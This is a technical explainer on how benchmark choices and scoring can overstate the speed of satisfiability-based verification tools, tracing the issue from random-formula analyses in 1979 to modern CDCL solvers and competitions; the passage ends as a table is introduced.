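# When Safety Checking Tools Look Efficient Only Because Benchmarks Suit Them

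## What a checking tool does and how its speed is measured

A checker, or verifier, is a program that tries to decide whether a system always has a given property. The system may be a circuit, software or a neural network. The property is a precise statement about the system's behaviour, such as that two signals at a crossing never show green together, that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that a tiny change to an image never changes the label a network gives it. A checker is supposed to cover every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought of trying, so engineers want a checker where a mistake would be expensive or dangerous.

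Researchers judge checkers mostly by running them on a benchmark set, a collection of instances that each pair one system with one property. They count how many instances each tool solves and measure how fast it solves them. In several fields, from the late 1970s to the present, such results turned out to depend on features that the instances happened to share. On other instances, the same tools were too slow to be useful or gave wrong answers.

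### Three answers, and a tool that splits cases

A checker can answer "safe", or it can answer "unsafe" and supply a counterexample, which is a specific input or sequence of steps on which the property fails. It can also give no answer, because it ran out of time or memory or gave up.

Many checkers translate the system into a logical formula that is true exactly when the system misbehaves. They then check whether any assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true. This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and programs that solve it are called SAT solvers. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample. If none exists, the formula is unsatisfiable and the system is safe.

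A checker is sound if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer. Neither property guarantees that a checker is useful. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a program that tries every possible input is both sound and complete but takes too long to be useful for most systems.

Suppose a checker cannot directly settle $k$ yes/no questions about a system, such as whether a switch is on, so it tries every combination of answers. That makes $2^k$ cases. At one millisecond per case, $k = 15$ takes about 33 seconds, $k = 20$ takes seventeen and a half minutes, and $k = 40$ takes about 35 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more questions in the same time.

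The worst case of a tool is its longest running time on any instance of a given size, and growth as steep as this is called a blow-up. Somebody who tests the tool on a benchmark set where $k$ is at most 15 will never see the blow-up, because every run ends within 33 seconds. The instances in such a set can still be large, since people measure size in gates, lines of code or neurons, and a huge circuit can have $k = 5$ while a small one has $k = 40$. An instance family is a series of instances of one kind that can grow without limit, and showing the blow-up requires a family in which $k$ grows too.

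### What "NP-complete" does and doesn't say

SAT is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a program can quickly check any proposed solution, and that every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be translated into SAT. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post for newcomers on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and either all of them have a fast method or none does. Most computer scientists believe that none does, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

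PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. They are the hardest problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. They come up when checking whether a system that runs step by step can ever reach a bad state. The shortest route to that state may be exponentially long, so even writing down the counterexample can take too much time.

Both labels describe the worst case. They give reason to believe that some instances are hard for every tool, but they don't show which ones, how common they are, or whether anyone will meet them in practice. Fortnow notes that even if no method is fast in general, there may be solvers "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about". A method could also be fast in theory but too slow ever to use. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), similarly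 describes solvers as often dealing with SAT very efficiently but taking exponential time on some practical instances.

Many researchers had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT (SAT with at most three variables per clause) takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for $n$ variables and some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it, Anthropic in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method is $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, whose exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. The result doesn't carry over to NP problems in general.

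The new method does not change the speed of actual checkers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the method is plain exhaustive search until the input reaches $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method will never beat CDCL, the search method inside most modern SAT solvers.

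### How competitions keep score

Theory doesn't settle which tools work well in practice, so people compare their speed experimentally, often in annual competitions. Every tool gets the same instances, hardware and time limit. A run that reaches the limit without an answer is called a timeout.

*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets a limit of 20 minutes per instance for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving with arithmetic and other theories. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for solvers that handle weighted sums of true/false variables, allows one hour. The case-splitting tool would reach $k = 20$ under the shorter limit and $k = 21$ under the longer one.

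The simplest score is the number of instances solved. A common alternative is PAR-2, the penalised average time, which counts a solved instance as its running time and an unsolved one as twice the time limit. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition reports the total instead of the average, which gives the same order. One entrant there solved 10 of 585 optimisation instances and scored 4,140,002, which is 575 penalties of 7,200 seconds plus two seconds of running time. The two scores can rank solvers differently. On those 585 instances, the solver ranked sixth by PAR-2 had solved six more than the runner-up, but much more slowly.

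Either way, the score limits how much a failure can count against a tool. An instance that needed one more minute counts the same as one that needed 35 years. Suppose the case-splitting tool gets an hour for each of 100 instances, 95 with $k = 15$ and five with $k = 40$. It solves 95% of them, with a penalised average of about six and a half minutes. Without the time limit, its average would be about 1.7 years.

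### Reordered copies of one instance

Brglez, Li and Stallmann (2002), in *The Role of a Skeptic Agent in Testing and Benchmarking*, asked how meaningful a single measured time is. Their "skeptic" was a procedure that takes one formula and makes copies that differ only on the surface. The mildest version of the procedure shuffles the clauses and the terms within them. Another also renames the variables, another swaps true and false for some variables, and the most thorough does all of this. Every copy has the same structure and the same number of solutions, so a good solver should need about the same time for each.

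The solvers of the day fell far short. Among the test formulas, hole8 encodes the false statement that nine pigeons fit into eight holes with one pigeon per hole, and hole10 does the same for eleven pigeons and ten holes. The table gives the times in seconds, with a limit of 1,800, for the original formulas and for 32 thoroughly scrambled copies of each.

| Solver | hole8, original | hole8, copies | hole10, original | hole10, copies |
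| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chaff | 1.25 | 9.49 to 26.3 | 47.1 | 320 to 736 |
| sato | 6.76 | 1.43 to 2.60 | 98.8 | 158 to 206 |
| satire | 6.31 | 411 to timeout | 288 | all timeouts |

Chaff is faster than sato on both published originals, but on the copies, sato's slowest run is faster than chaff's fastest. Anyone who compared the two solvers only on the originals would have picked the wrong one for this kind of problem.

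Results varied more on satisfiable formulas. On 128 copies of one formula with 250 variables, sato took from 0.13 to 678 seconds. For hanoi5, a formula for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, satire solved the original in about 100 seconds while the other two solvers timed out, but none of the three solved any renamed copy.

A solver has to pick a variable to try first and a value to try first, and the file often influences these choices. The technical report *Actin* (2007) points out that the solver MiniSat always tries "false" first, so swapping the two values sends the search down the opposite branch. The original order is often helpful. Biere and Heule explain in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* that it tends to reflect the structure of the encoded problem, which helps solvers make their first decisions.

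Solvers have become more robust since then, but not completely. *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (2024) tested Kissat-MAB, a winner of the 2021 SAT Competition, with 100 random starting orders for each instance. For a third of the satisfiable instances, the best order made the solver at least 32 times faster. Because this figure uses the best of 100 tries, it measures how much a lucky order can help, not how much a typical run varies. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) describes a milder test that shuffles only the order of the assertions in a file. In most categories, a small share of the queries were unstable. For example, the solver cvc5 was unstable on 6% of a random selection of queries from bounded model checking.

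Biere and Heule also qualify the 2002 result. In their experiments, scrambling substantially changed the times of individual solvers but had little effect on the rankings. The chaff and sato reversal is therefore probably not typical of a whole competition, where luck on one instance partly cancels luck on another, but it is still a good reason to distrust a comparison on a handful of files.

Variation was much smaller on unsatisfiable formulas, both in the work of Brglez and colleagues and in the Kissat-MAB experiment. This is to be expected, because a search may happen to reach a counterexample early, but a proof that none exists has to cover the whole space, whatever the order. How quickly a tool reaches a "safe" verdict therefore depends less on the order of the file and more on the structure of the instance.

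### Three ways a benchmark set can suit a tool

Shuffling leaves the structure of an instance alone, so it can't reveal a benchmark set that suits a tool because of structure.

This most likely happens innocently, when the instances come from one kind of source and share a structure that the tool exploits. Engineers who build circuits in separate, comprehensible blocks may keep $k$ small in every design they submit. A set of such designs can still be large and realistic, and look difficult. SMT-COMP's organisers prefer "real-world" benchmarks, which is sensible for users but also ties the results to whatever real projects currently have in common. The results are a fair guide to new systems from the same source, but they offer little information about systems from elsewhere.

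Tools and instances can also adapt to each other. Developers try out ideas on the public benchmarks and keep what helps, and Biere and Heule note that evaluations rarely use cross-validation or other guards against over-fitting. SMT-COMP scrambles its files and treats recognising a benchmark by its syntax as cheating, but this prevents little beyond the crudest over-fitting. Tools can also affect which instances are selected. In two SMT-COMP tracks, the organisers drop instances of unknown status unless some sound solver has already produced the kind of answer the track needs, which excludes instances that no solver can solve. In the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, one entrant openly submitted 156 instances of the "market split" problem together with a solver that handles nothing else. The organisers allow no submitter more than 5% of the selected set and rank solvers on all instances, including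 those a solver doesn't support, so the submission did no harm and the solver came last in the optimisation ranking.

The instances may also be easy. A generator, a program that produces instances automatically, can produce thousands that look alike and are nearly all trivial, so good results on them are weak evidence that a solver is fast. Easy instances are also common in collections from other sources. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's organisers called an instance easy if five reference solvers, two of them from the bottom of the previous year's ranking, all solved it in under a minute. They found that 7,430 of their 20,906 decision instances were easy, and they now aim to keep such instances to 20% of the selection. SMT-COMP removes from its main track any instance that every solver has solved in under a second. These filters take little effort and are worth having, but they do nothing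 about shared structure. An instance with $k = 15$ takes the case-splitting tool 33 seconds, so it would pass SMT-COMP's filter.

### Failures that show and failures that don't

When an instance doesn't suit a tool, the best outcome is a timeout. This may be very inconvenient, but the user knows that the system hasn't been checked. A false safe verdict, which calls an unsafe system safe, looks the same as a correct one. It can even improve a tool's score, because a tool that wrongly skips half its cases finishes in half the time.

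Wrong "unsafe" verdicts are easier to catch than wrong "safe" ones, since anyone can run the counterexample and see whether the property fails. Catching a wrong "safe" verdict requires the ground truth, meaning the right answer known independently of the tools under test, and benchmark sets often lack it. Winterer and colleagues call a solver sound if it makes no error on instances of known status, which is a weaker condition than never making an error. Where the status is unknown, any definite answer counts as correct, but if two solvers that are sound in this sense contradict each other, the organisers remove the instance from the results. An error on an instance of unknown status therefore counts as correct if all the solvers make it or if only one solver answers.

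The remedy is a certificate, a proof that a small, simple program can check quickly, however long it took to find. Even so, the Pseudo-Boolean Competition accepts proofs of up to 100 gigabytes and gives the proof checkers five hours. In its decision track, the best certifying solver answered "unsatisfiable" 249 times, and the proof checkers confirmed 244 of those answers. The overall winner of that track, Local-PB, also answered "unsatisfiable" 244 times, but it did not compete in the certified ranking, so the organisers could compare its answers only with those of other solvers and with results from earlier years.

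## Satisfiability of random formulas, 1979 to 1996

In 1979, Allen Goldberg proved that a simple method for SAT takes polynomial time on average. The proof was correct, but it averaged over random formulas so easy that guessing solves nearly all of them. Because this benchmark was a probability distribution rather than a collection of files, anyone can calculate exactly how easy the formulas were.

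### The Davis-Putnam procedure

The method was a simplified form of the Davis-Putnam procedure, which dates from the early 1960s. It works on a formula written as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution must make at least one literal true in every clause.

Whenever the procedure makes a literal true, it deletes all clauses that contain the literal, since they now hold, and strikes the opposite literal out of the remaining clauses. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

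1. If no clauses are left, report "satisfiable".
2. If some clause has lost all its literals, report a dead end, because nothing can make an empty clause true.
3. If some clause has a single literal left (a unit clause), make that literal true.
4. If a variable occurs only negated or only unnegated (a pure literal), make that literal true, which can't hurt any clause.
5. Otherwise, split: pick a variable, try one value, and if that leads only to dead ends, try the other.

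An example is the formula with the four clauses ($x$ or $y$), (not $x$ or $y$), (not $y$ or $z$) and (not $y$ or not $z$). No rule before the last one applies, so the procedure splits on $x$. If $x$ is true, the second clause shrinks to $y$, which forces $y$ to be true. The last two clauses then require $z$ to be both true and false, which is impossible. If $x$ is false, the first clause forces $y$ to be true, and the same contradiction follows. Both branches fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

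Only splitting can make the running time explode: as with the case-splitting tool, $k$ nested splits can mean $2^k$ branches.

### Goldberg's average

Goldberg analysed a version that only splits, without the unit-clause and pure-literal rules. His random formulas have $m$ clauses over $n$ variables. Independently for each clause and variable, the variable appears unnegated with probability $p$, negated with probability $p$, and not at all with probability $1-2p$. When $p = 1/3$, all formulas of a given size are equally likely, so the distribution looks neutral.

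The average time was polynomial for any fixed $p$. Goldberg, Purdom and Brown (1982), in *Average Time Analyses of Simplified Davis-Putnam Procedures*, extended the result to a version that also handles pure literals. *A History of Satisfiability* reports that the 1979 result got a lot of attention, and that ten years later some people still considered it the definitive probabilistic result on SAT algorithms.

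Birnbaum and Lozinskii (2011), in *The Good Old Davis-Putnam Procedure Helps Counting Models*, repeated the analysis for a version that counts all solutions, and their estimate shows why it is fast. With $p = 1/3$, each literal occurs in about a third of the clauses. Each side of a split therefore deletes about a third of them, and about $(2/3)^h m$ remain after $h$ nested splits. No clauses are left at a depth of about $\log_{1.5} m$, which gives a search tree with about $2m^{1.71}$ nodes. For 200 clauses, the depth is about 13 and the tree has about 17,000 nodes. The number of variables hardly matters, because about 13 nested splits remove all the clauses whether there are 50 variables or 5,000. Their rigorous bound on the average time is $O(m^2 n)$.

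### A random guess does as well

Franco and Paull (1983), in *Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure for solving the satisfiability problem*, replied that nearly all of these formulas are trivial. Choose any assignment at all, for example "everything true". It falsifies a clause only if the clause lacks, for every variable, the one literal that the assignment makes true. With $p = 1/3$, the clause lacks each such literal with probability 2/3, so for 50 variables the probability of a false clause is

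$$(2/3)^{50} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-9}.$$

With 200 clauses, the chance that any of them is false is at most 200 times this probability, or about 3 in 10 million. The formula would need more than 600 million clauses for a blind guess to falsify one on average. The chance is so small because the clauses contain 33 literals on average, and a single true literal makes a clause true.

As checking problems, these formulas correspond to systems that misbehave on almost every input, so ordinary testing would find the fault on the first try. According to *A History of Satisfiability*, Goldberg did not mention how often the distribution produces unsatisfiable formulas, the kind that a safe system gives.

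Choosing a smaller $p$ doesn't help much. A random guess almost always works on large formulas when $p$ is above $\ln(m)/n$, and when $p$ is below $\ln(m)/2n$, the formula almost always contains an empty clause, which a program can find by reading the file. Difficult formulas can be common only between these two values, where the average clause has between $\ln m$ and $2\ln m$ literals, or roughly 5 to 11 for a formula with 200 clauses.

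Franco (1984), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems*, presented the two tricks as algorithms. One guesses until a guess works, and the other looks for an empty clause. Together they solve almost the whole distribution in polynomial time with high probability. Franco added that this has "little practical meaning", since a real instance is unlikely to be solved by guessing or to contain an empty clause.

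Researchers kept improving the algorithms for this distribution anyway. By 1997 they had methods with polynomial average time for nearly every choice of parameters, which *A History of Satisfiability* calls "rather disturbing", given how hard SAT is in many applications. By then, most of the field had moved to a different distribution.

### Clauses of fixed length

Franco and Paull had proposed the replacement themselves. Every clause has exactly $k$ different variables, chosen at random, and each is negated with probability 1/2. Here $k$ is the clause length, not the number of splits. For $k = 3$, the result is called random 3-SAT.

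*Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure* showed that for every $k \ge 3$ and every fixed ratio of clauses to variables, the algorithm that Goldberg had analysed almost always takes exponentially many steps. Rosenthal, Plotkin and Franco (1987) corrected the paper in *Correction to Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure*, and *A History of Satisfiability* still gives the result as stated here.

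With the same 50 variables and 200 clauses, a given literal occurs in only 6 clauses on average in random 3-SAT, compared with 67 under Goldberg's distribution. A split therefore deletes only 3% of the clauses, and the search has to go much deeper.

The reply also had a weakness, because it holds even for formulas with very few clauses, which better methods solve easily. According to *A History of Satisfiability*, the pure-literal rule alone almost always solves random 3-SAT up to 1.63 clauses per variable. We can infer from exponential time at such ratios that the version without the rule is poor, but we learn little about the formulas.

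Franco and Paull also found a ratio of clauses to variables above which random formulas are almost always unsatisfiable. A fixed assignment makes a random three-literal clause true with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is $2^n(7/8)^m$. This tends to zero once $m/n$ exceeds $\ln 2/\ln(8/7) \approx 5.19$. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas actually occurs at a lower ratio. Franco reported in 1984 that in experiments it was near 4, and that random instances are hardest where about half of them have a solution. He also conceded that his group had not found any algorithm effective at showing that a fixed-length formula has no solution, which a checker must do for every safe system.

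### The peak near 4.3 clauses per variable

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, turned this into a method for generating benchmarks. They noted that random formulas often seem surprisingly easy, but showed in large-scale experiments that the right distribution and parameters produce hard ones. They ran a Davis-Putnam procedure with only the unit-clause and splitting rules on random 3-SAT and on formulas with mixed clause lengths, and varied the number of clauses per variable.

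As the number of clauses per variable increased, the work needed to solve random 3-SAT formulas rose and then fell, with a peak near 4.3. This is also about where the formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, which researchers call a phase transition by analogy with physics. Formulas with few clauses have many solutions, so the search soon finds one, while formulas with many clauses lead to contradictions after a few splits. Near the peak, a branch can require many splits before it reaches a contradiction.

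The mixed-length formulas looked much easier. *Algorithms for the Satisfiability (SAT) Problem*, by Gu, Purdom and colleagues, shows the same contrast in timings for formulas with 50 variables and 100 to 500 clauses. The timings form a pronounced hump for fixed-length formulas but a nearly flat line for mixed-length formulas with the same average clause length.

Mitchell and colleagues conjectured that the hard formulas would be hard for any reasonable algorithm. Larrabee and Tsuji (1992) supported this conjecture in *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas*, with more data and a wider range of sizes. They also found that the transition gets sharper as formulas grow, with the share of satisfiable formulas rising at every ratio below 4.2.

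Formulas to the right of the peak are only relatively easy. When the Davis-Putnam procedure reports "unsatisfiable", its search amounts to a proof by resolution, a simple rule that derives new clauses from old ones. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that the shortest such proof therefore sets a minimum for the running time. Gu and colleagues cite a result that above a certain ratio, nearly all random formulas of fixed clause length need exponentially long resolution proofs. Adding clauses makes the exponent smaller, but at any fixed ratio the proof length still grows exponentially.

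The sharp transition also makes random formulas a risky test of correctness. *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (2019) points out that away from the threshold, a program can answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" just by counting the clauses and almost always be right. On benchmarks drawn from those regions, such a program would be faster than every real solver. But it would give a false safe verdict on every unsafe system whose formula had many clauses.

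### Rare hard formulas among easy ones

Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, re-examined the regions generally considered easy. They used mixed-length formulas like Goldberg's but discarded empty and unit clauses and kept the average clause length at about 3.6 literals, which removed the trivial cases Franco and Paull had found. They measured difficulty by the number of branches in the search and recorded the hardest formula at each ratio as well as the median.

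The medians confirmed the accepted picture. At 100 variables, the median number of branches peaked near the phase transition and never exceeded 9. The hardest formulas, however, occurred at other ratios. The table compares the hardest formula at the ratio where the median was highest with the hardest formula found at any ratio. The last row comes from a follow-up paper, *The satisfiability constraint gap* (Gent and Walsh, 1996).

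| Formulas | Tested per ratio | Hardest at the median's peak (branches) | Hardest anywhere (branches) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed, 100 variables | 1,000 | 623, at ratio 4.0 | 9,471, at ratio 2.6 |
| Mixed, 150 variables | 1,000 | 8,982, at ratio 3.8 | 981,018, at ratio 2.6 |
| Mixed, 250 variables, better choice of splits | 5,000 | 576, at ratio 3.8 | 907,614, at ratio 2.6 |
| 3-SAT, 50 variables, no pure-literal rule | 100,000 | 1,238, at ratio 4.5 | 98,996, at ratio 2.0 |
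| Mixed, 100 variables (1996) | 100,000 | 10,959, at ratio 3.9 | 185,902, at ratio 2.9 |

More than 99% of the mixed formulas at ratio 2.6 were satisfiable, as was every formula at ratio 2.0 in the 3-SAT experiment. When Gent and Walsh switched off the pure-literal rule, one 100-variable formula from the easy region took over 350 million branches, about a week of computing. That is more than the same program needed for a thousand 100-variable formulas from the hard region of random 3-SAT combined.

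The median doesn't reflect these rare, very hard formulas. At 150 variables, the one formula that needed 981,018 branches adds 981 branches to the mean for its sample of 1,000, but the median would be the same if that formula had needed a billion. A competition would record one timeout and a success rate of 99.9%.

The mean reflects such formulas only if the sample happens to contain one. With 1,000 formulas per ratio, Gent and Walsh found the highest mean, 62.5 branches, at ratio 2.4. With 100,000 per ratio, the highest was 35.0 at ratio 3.6, near the phase transition. They expected the peak of the mean to move permanently into the mostly satisfiable region as formulas get larger. The observed worst case also depends heavily on how many formulas are tested. In the first and last rows of the table, a sample a hundred times larger contained a formula twenty times harder.

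The exceptional formulas were even rarer in random 3-SAT. They had no visible effect even on the curve that excludes only the hardest 1 in 10,000 formulas, so a benchmark set of 50 formulas from that region would have less than a 0.5% chance of containing one.

Gent and Walsh traced the problem to bad early splits. In the formula that took a week, the first split led to a subproblem with no solution, and the program spent all but one of its millions of branches there. When they shuffled and renamed the original formula, the program solved more than half of the copies on the first branch. The subproblem had a proof with two branches, but the full procedure needed a median of 1,497 branches across 500 shuffled copies.

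The follow-up paper explains why the short proofs are hard to find. Such a formula, or a subproblem reached early in the search, often contains a small set of clauses that contradict one another, hidden among many irrelevant ones. At low ratios, the pure literal rule settles most variables without guessing, and at high ratios the unit clause rule does. In between, neither rule applies often. The two rules together settled 73.5 variables per split at ratio 1.3 and 33.8 at ratio 5.2, but only 9.8 at ratio 2.5, close to where the worst cases were.

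These results cover only one family of programs. The rare hard formulas have short proofs, so a cleverer search might solve them easily, but Gent and Walsh left open whether more intelligent backtracking would. Choosing splits more carefully did not remove the problem, though it then appeared only in larger formulas. Hard formulas near the phase transition stayed hard when shuffled, and their difficulty varied by about a factor of ten, compared with a factor of ten thousand at ratio 2.0. Formulas near the transition are therefore better for comparing programs on reliably difficult instances, but poor for finding a program's worst case.

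### Random formulas as benchmarks

By the mid-1990s, "random formulas" could mean instances that a guess could solve, instances that complete solvers could handle only up to a few hundred variables, or mostly easy instances with a rare, extremely hard one among them. In *Some pitfalls for experimenters with random SAT* (1996), Mitchell and Levesque used examples from the literature to urge experimenters to understand a distribution's properties, particularly where its phase transition lies, before designing an experiment around it.

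The advice is needed because the choice of distribution can be hard for outsiders to see. UBC's *Randomly generated instances*, a page in a public benchmark library, describes 50 mixed-length formulas with 100 variables and 800 or 900 clauses. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether the formulas are harder than a 3-SAT instance with 100 variables and 430 clauses, even though they sound larger.

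Even well-designed experiments on random formulas face a more basic objection, that practical formulas are not random. Gu and colleagues report that some experiments strongly suggest "little correlation" between an algorithm's performance on random inputs and on practical ones. Local search, which starts from a guess and repairs it step by step, is faster than complete methods on some random formulas but can be slower on formulas from applications. Gu and colleagues also call the phase transition an artefact of certain probabilistic models and write that nobody had yet observed it in practical inputs.

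They nevertheless defend work on random formulas because these have a symmetry, rare in practical formulas, that makes mathematical analysis possible. Franco and Paull needed that symmetry to calculate how easy Goldberg's instances were. No comparable calculation exists for a collection of industrial files, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the files have in common.

Some researchers were already testing solvers on formulas from practical problems. In *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances*, Bayardo and Schrag (1997) tested an enhanced Davis-Putnam procedure, an early relative of today's CDCL solvers, on large formulas from planning, scheduling, and circuit diagnosis and synthesis.

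## Satisfiability solvers on industrial and on hand-built formulas

Twenty years after Bayardo and Schrag's experiments, solvers of the same general kind could handle far larger formulas, but a formula's size was evidently a poor guide to its difficulty. In the 2017 SAT Competition, one solver took 69 minutes to prove that a formula with 8,905,808 variables and 32 million clauses has no solution. Yet no solver settled another formula, with only 222 variables and 777 clauses, within the limit of 5,000 seconds. *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks* (Elffers, Giráldez Cru and colleagues, 2018) presents this contrast as a puzzle.

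Solver competitions separate industrial formulas from crafted ones. Industrial formulas come from tasks such as checking hardware and software. Researchers build crafted formulas by hand, usually to encode a mathematical statement, and these are often much smaller than industrial formulas but much harder to solve.

### How CDCL works

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) dates from the mid-1990s and extends the Davis-Putnam search with a memory. Whenever a branch fails, the solver works out which combination of values caused the failure and records a new clause that rules the combination out. It repeats these steps:

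1. Decide: pick a variable and guess its value. Most solvers prefer variables that took part in recent conflicts.
2. Propagate: apply the unit-clause rule until it forces no more values.
3. Learn: if some clause has become false, trace back the clauses that forced its literals to be false, combine them into a new clause, and add it to the formula.
4. Jump back: undo guesses until the new clause can force a value.
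5. Clean up: now and then, erase learnt clauses that look useless, or restart, which means dropping all guesses but keeping the learnt clauses.

The formula is satisfiable if every variable has a value and no clause is false. It is unsatisfiable if a conflict occurs when no guesses are left to undo.

The earlier example had the clauses ($x$ or $y$), (not $x$ or $y$), (not $y$ or $z$) and (not $y$ or not $z$). Suppose the solver guesses that $x$ is true. The second clause forces $y$ to be true, the third forces $z$ to be true, and the fourth is now false. The solver combines the fourth clause with the third, which had forced $z$. Since $z$ can't be both true and false, the two clauses imply (not $y$), which the solver learns as a new clause. It drops its guess and makes $y$ false. The first clause then forces $x$ to be true, which makes the second clause false. There is no guess left to undo,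 so the formula is unsatisfiable. CDCL reached the contradiction over $z$ only once, while the Davis-Putnam procedure reached it twice, once for each value of $x$.

Combining two clauses in this way is called the resolution rule. From ($v$ or $A$) and (not $v$ or $B$), where $A$ and $B$ stand for the remaining literals, it derives ($A$ or $B$). In the example, three applications derive first (not $y$), then ($y$), and finally the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, explain that the solver derives every learnt clause by resolution, so the clauses it learns on an unsatisfiable formula amount to a resolution proof. The solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof, up to a polynomial factor. This holds however the solver picks variables, restarts or erases clauses. Preprocessing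 doesn't remove this limit if it adds only clauses that resolution could derive.

Without clause learning, a solver's search produces only tree-like proofs, which must derive a clause again each time they use it. For some formulas, these proofs are exponentially longer than general resolution proofs. When Elffers and colleagues switched off clause learning in a modern solver, its performance on such formulas became drastically worse.

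### More pigeons than holes

The best-known formulas that defeat CDCL are the pigeonhole formulas, the family that includes hole8 and hole10, which have one more pigeon than holes. With 20 holes, the formula has a variable for each of the $21 \times 20 = 420$ combinations of pigeon and hole. Twenty-one clauses require each pigeon to sit in some hole. Another 4,200 clauses, one for each combination of a hole and one of the 210 pairs of pigeons, forbid the pair to share that hole. This makes 4,221 clauses, but counting the pigeons and holes is enough to see that the formula has no solution.

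In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. The theorem applies to any solver that reasons only by resolution. It doesn't give running times, but the 2002 timings of hole8 and hole10 allow a rough guess for 20 holes. Going from eight holes to ten multiplied chaff's time by 38 and sato's by 15. If those factors held for each further pair of holes, 20 holes would take sato about two years and chaff more than a century.

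A solver can avoid this difficulty by reasoning with sums. Adding the 21 statements "this pigeon sits in at least one hole" gives at least 21 placements, while adding the 20 statements "this hole contains at most one pigeon" gives at most 20. Deriving this contradiction takes about 40 additions. Solvers for weighted sums, like those in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, can reason this way, although they must first recognise "at most one" if the input lists it as 210 separate pairs for each hole.

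A solver can also avoid this difficulty by using symmetry. The holes are interchangeable, so it can assume that the last pigeon sits in the last hole. That leaves 20 pigeons and 19 holes, and after 20 such steps in total, one pigeon remains without a hole. Resolution has no rule that allows this assumption.

The pigeonhole formulas are therefore hard for one method of reasoning and easy for others, so they don't prove that automated checking is hopeless. They still matter to a user whose solver relies on plain CDCL, since any practical problem that tries to fit 21 tasks into 20 slots can contain the same formula. Elffers and colleagues also point out that every SAT algorithm has a corresponding proof system and shares its limits.

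### Short proofs that solvers miss

A solver may not find a short resolution proof even when one exists. CDCL can in principle match the best resolution proof to within a polynomial factor, but this result assumes that the solver always makes the right decisions and never erases a clause. To test how actual solvers do, Elffers and colleagues built nine families of unsatisfiable formulas, all with short resolution proofs, and ran them on a solver with adjustable settings. They tried more than 650 combinations of settings, which took hundreds of years of computing time.

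Some settings made easy formulas impossible for the solver. One family encodes the claim that a finite ordered set has no smallest element. The solver handled these formulas very easily when old conflicts quickly lost influence over its choice of variables, but couldn't solve them when old conflicts had more weight. On formulas that encode parity equations on a grid, erasing most learnt clauses caused timeouts. Frequent restarts were crucial for one family, but on formulas about cliques in graphs, the solver avoided timeouts only with restarts turned off. The researchers could not explain the clique result.

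No single setting was best for all formulas, so choosing a default means guessing which kinds of formulas users will have. A user cannot tell from a timeout whether no short resolution proof exists, as for the pigeonhole formulas, or whether one exists but the solver's heuristics led the search away from it.

Elffers and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments. They tested only unsatisfiable formulas, and some families had to be so small that the theorems about them no longer apply. They still preferred hand-built formulas to industrial ones because the available industrial formulas are few and very diverse, which makes it hard to draw statistically sound conclusions from them.

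### Backdoors

Researchers have tried to find out why many huge formulas are easy when some small ones are so hard. One proposal is that only a few variables matter. A strong backdoor is a set of variables for which every assignment of values allows simple propagation to settle the formula. With a strong backdoor of $k$ variables, a solver needs to try at most $2^k$ cases, just like the case-splitting tool. A weak backdoor needs only one assignment that leads to a solution, so it exists only for satisfiable formulas.

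Earlier work found weak backdoors with about 1% of the variables in many satisfiable industrial formulas, compared with about half in random ones. These percentages don't by themselves explain why solvers are fast on industrial formulas, because a backdoor limits the search only if its absolute size is small. In a formula with a million variables, 1% is 10,000, and no computer can try $2^{10{,}000}$ cases.

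In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) compared backdoors and other proposed explanations on 7,085 formulas, nearly all from past competitions. They considered it infeasible to find useful bounds on strong backdoors for such formulas, so they defined a kind of backdoor that takes learning and restarts into account. It is a set of variables such that a CDCL solver can settle the formula by guessing only those. On average, the backdoors they found contained 35% of the variables for application formulas (the competition's name for industrial ones), 58% for crafted formulas and 64% for random ones. The averages are in the expected order, but the standard deviation for application formulas was 34 percentage points, so many had large backdoors.

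The team then tested how well such measurements predict the logarithm of the time taken by MapleCOMSPS, the solver that won the main track of the 2016 competition. The table gives adjusted $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation that a model accounts for. "Agile" formulas come from SAGE, a program that generates test inputs for software. Treewidth measures how far a formula's graph is from being a tree.

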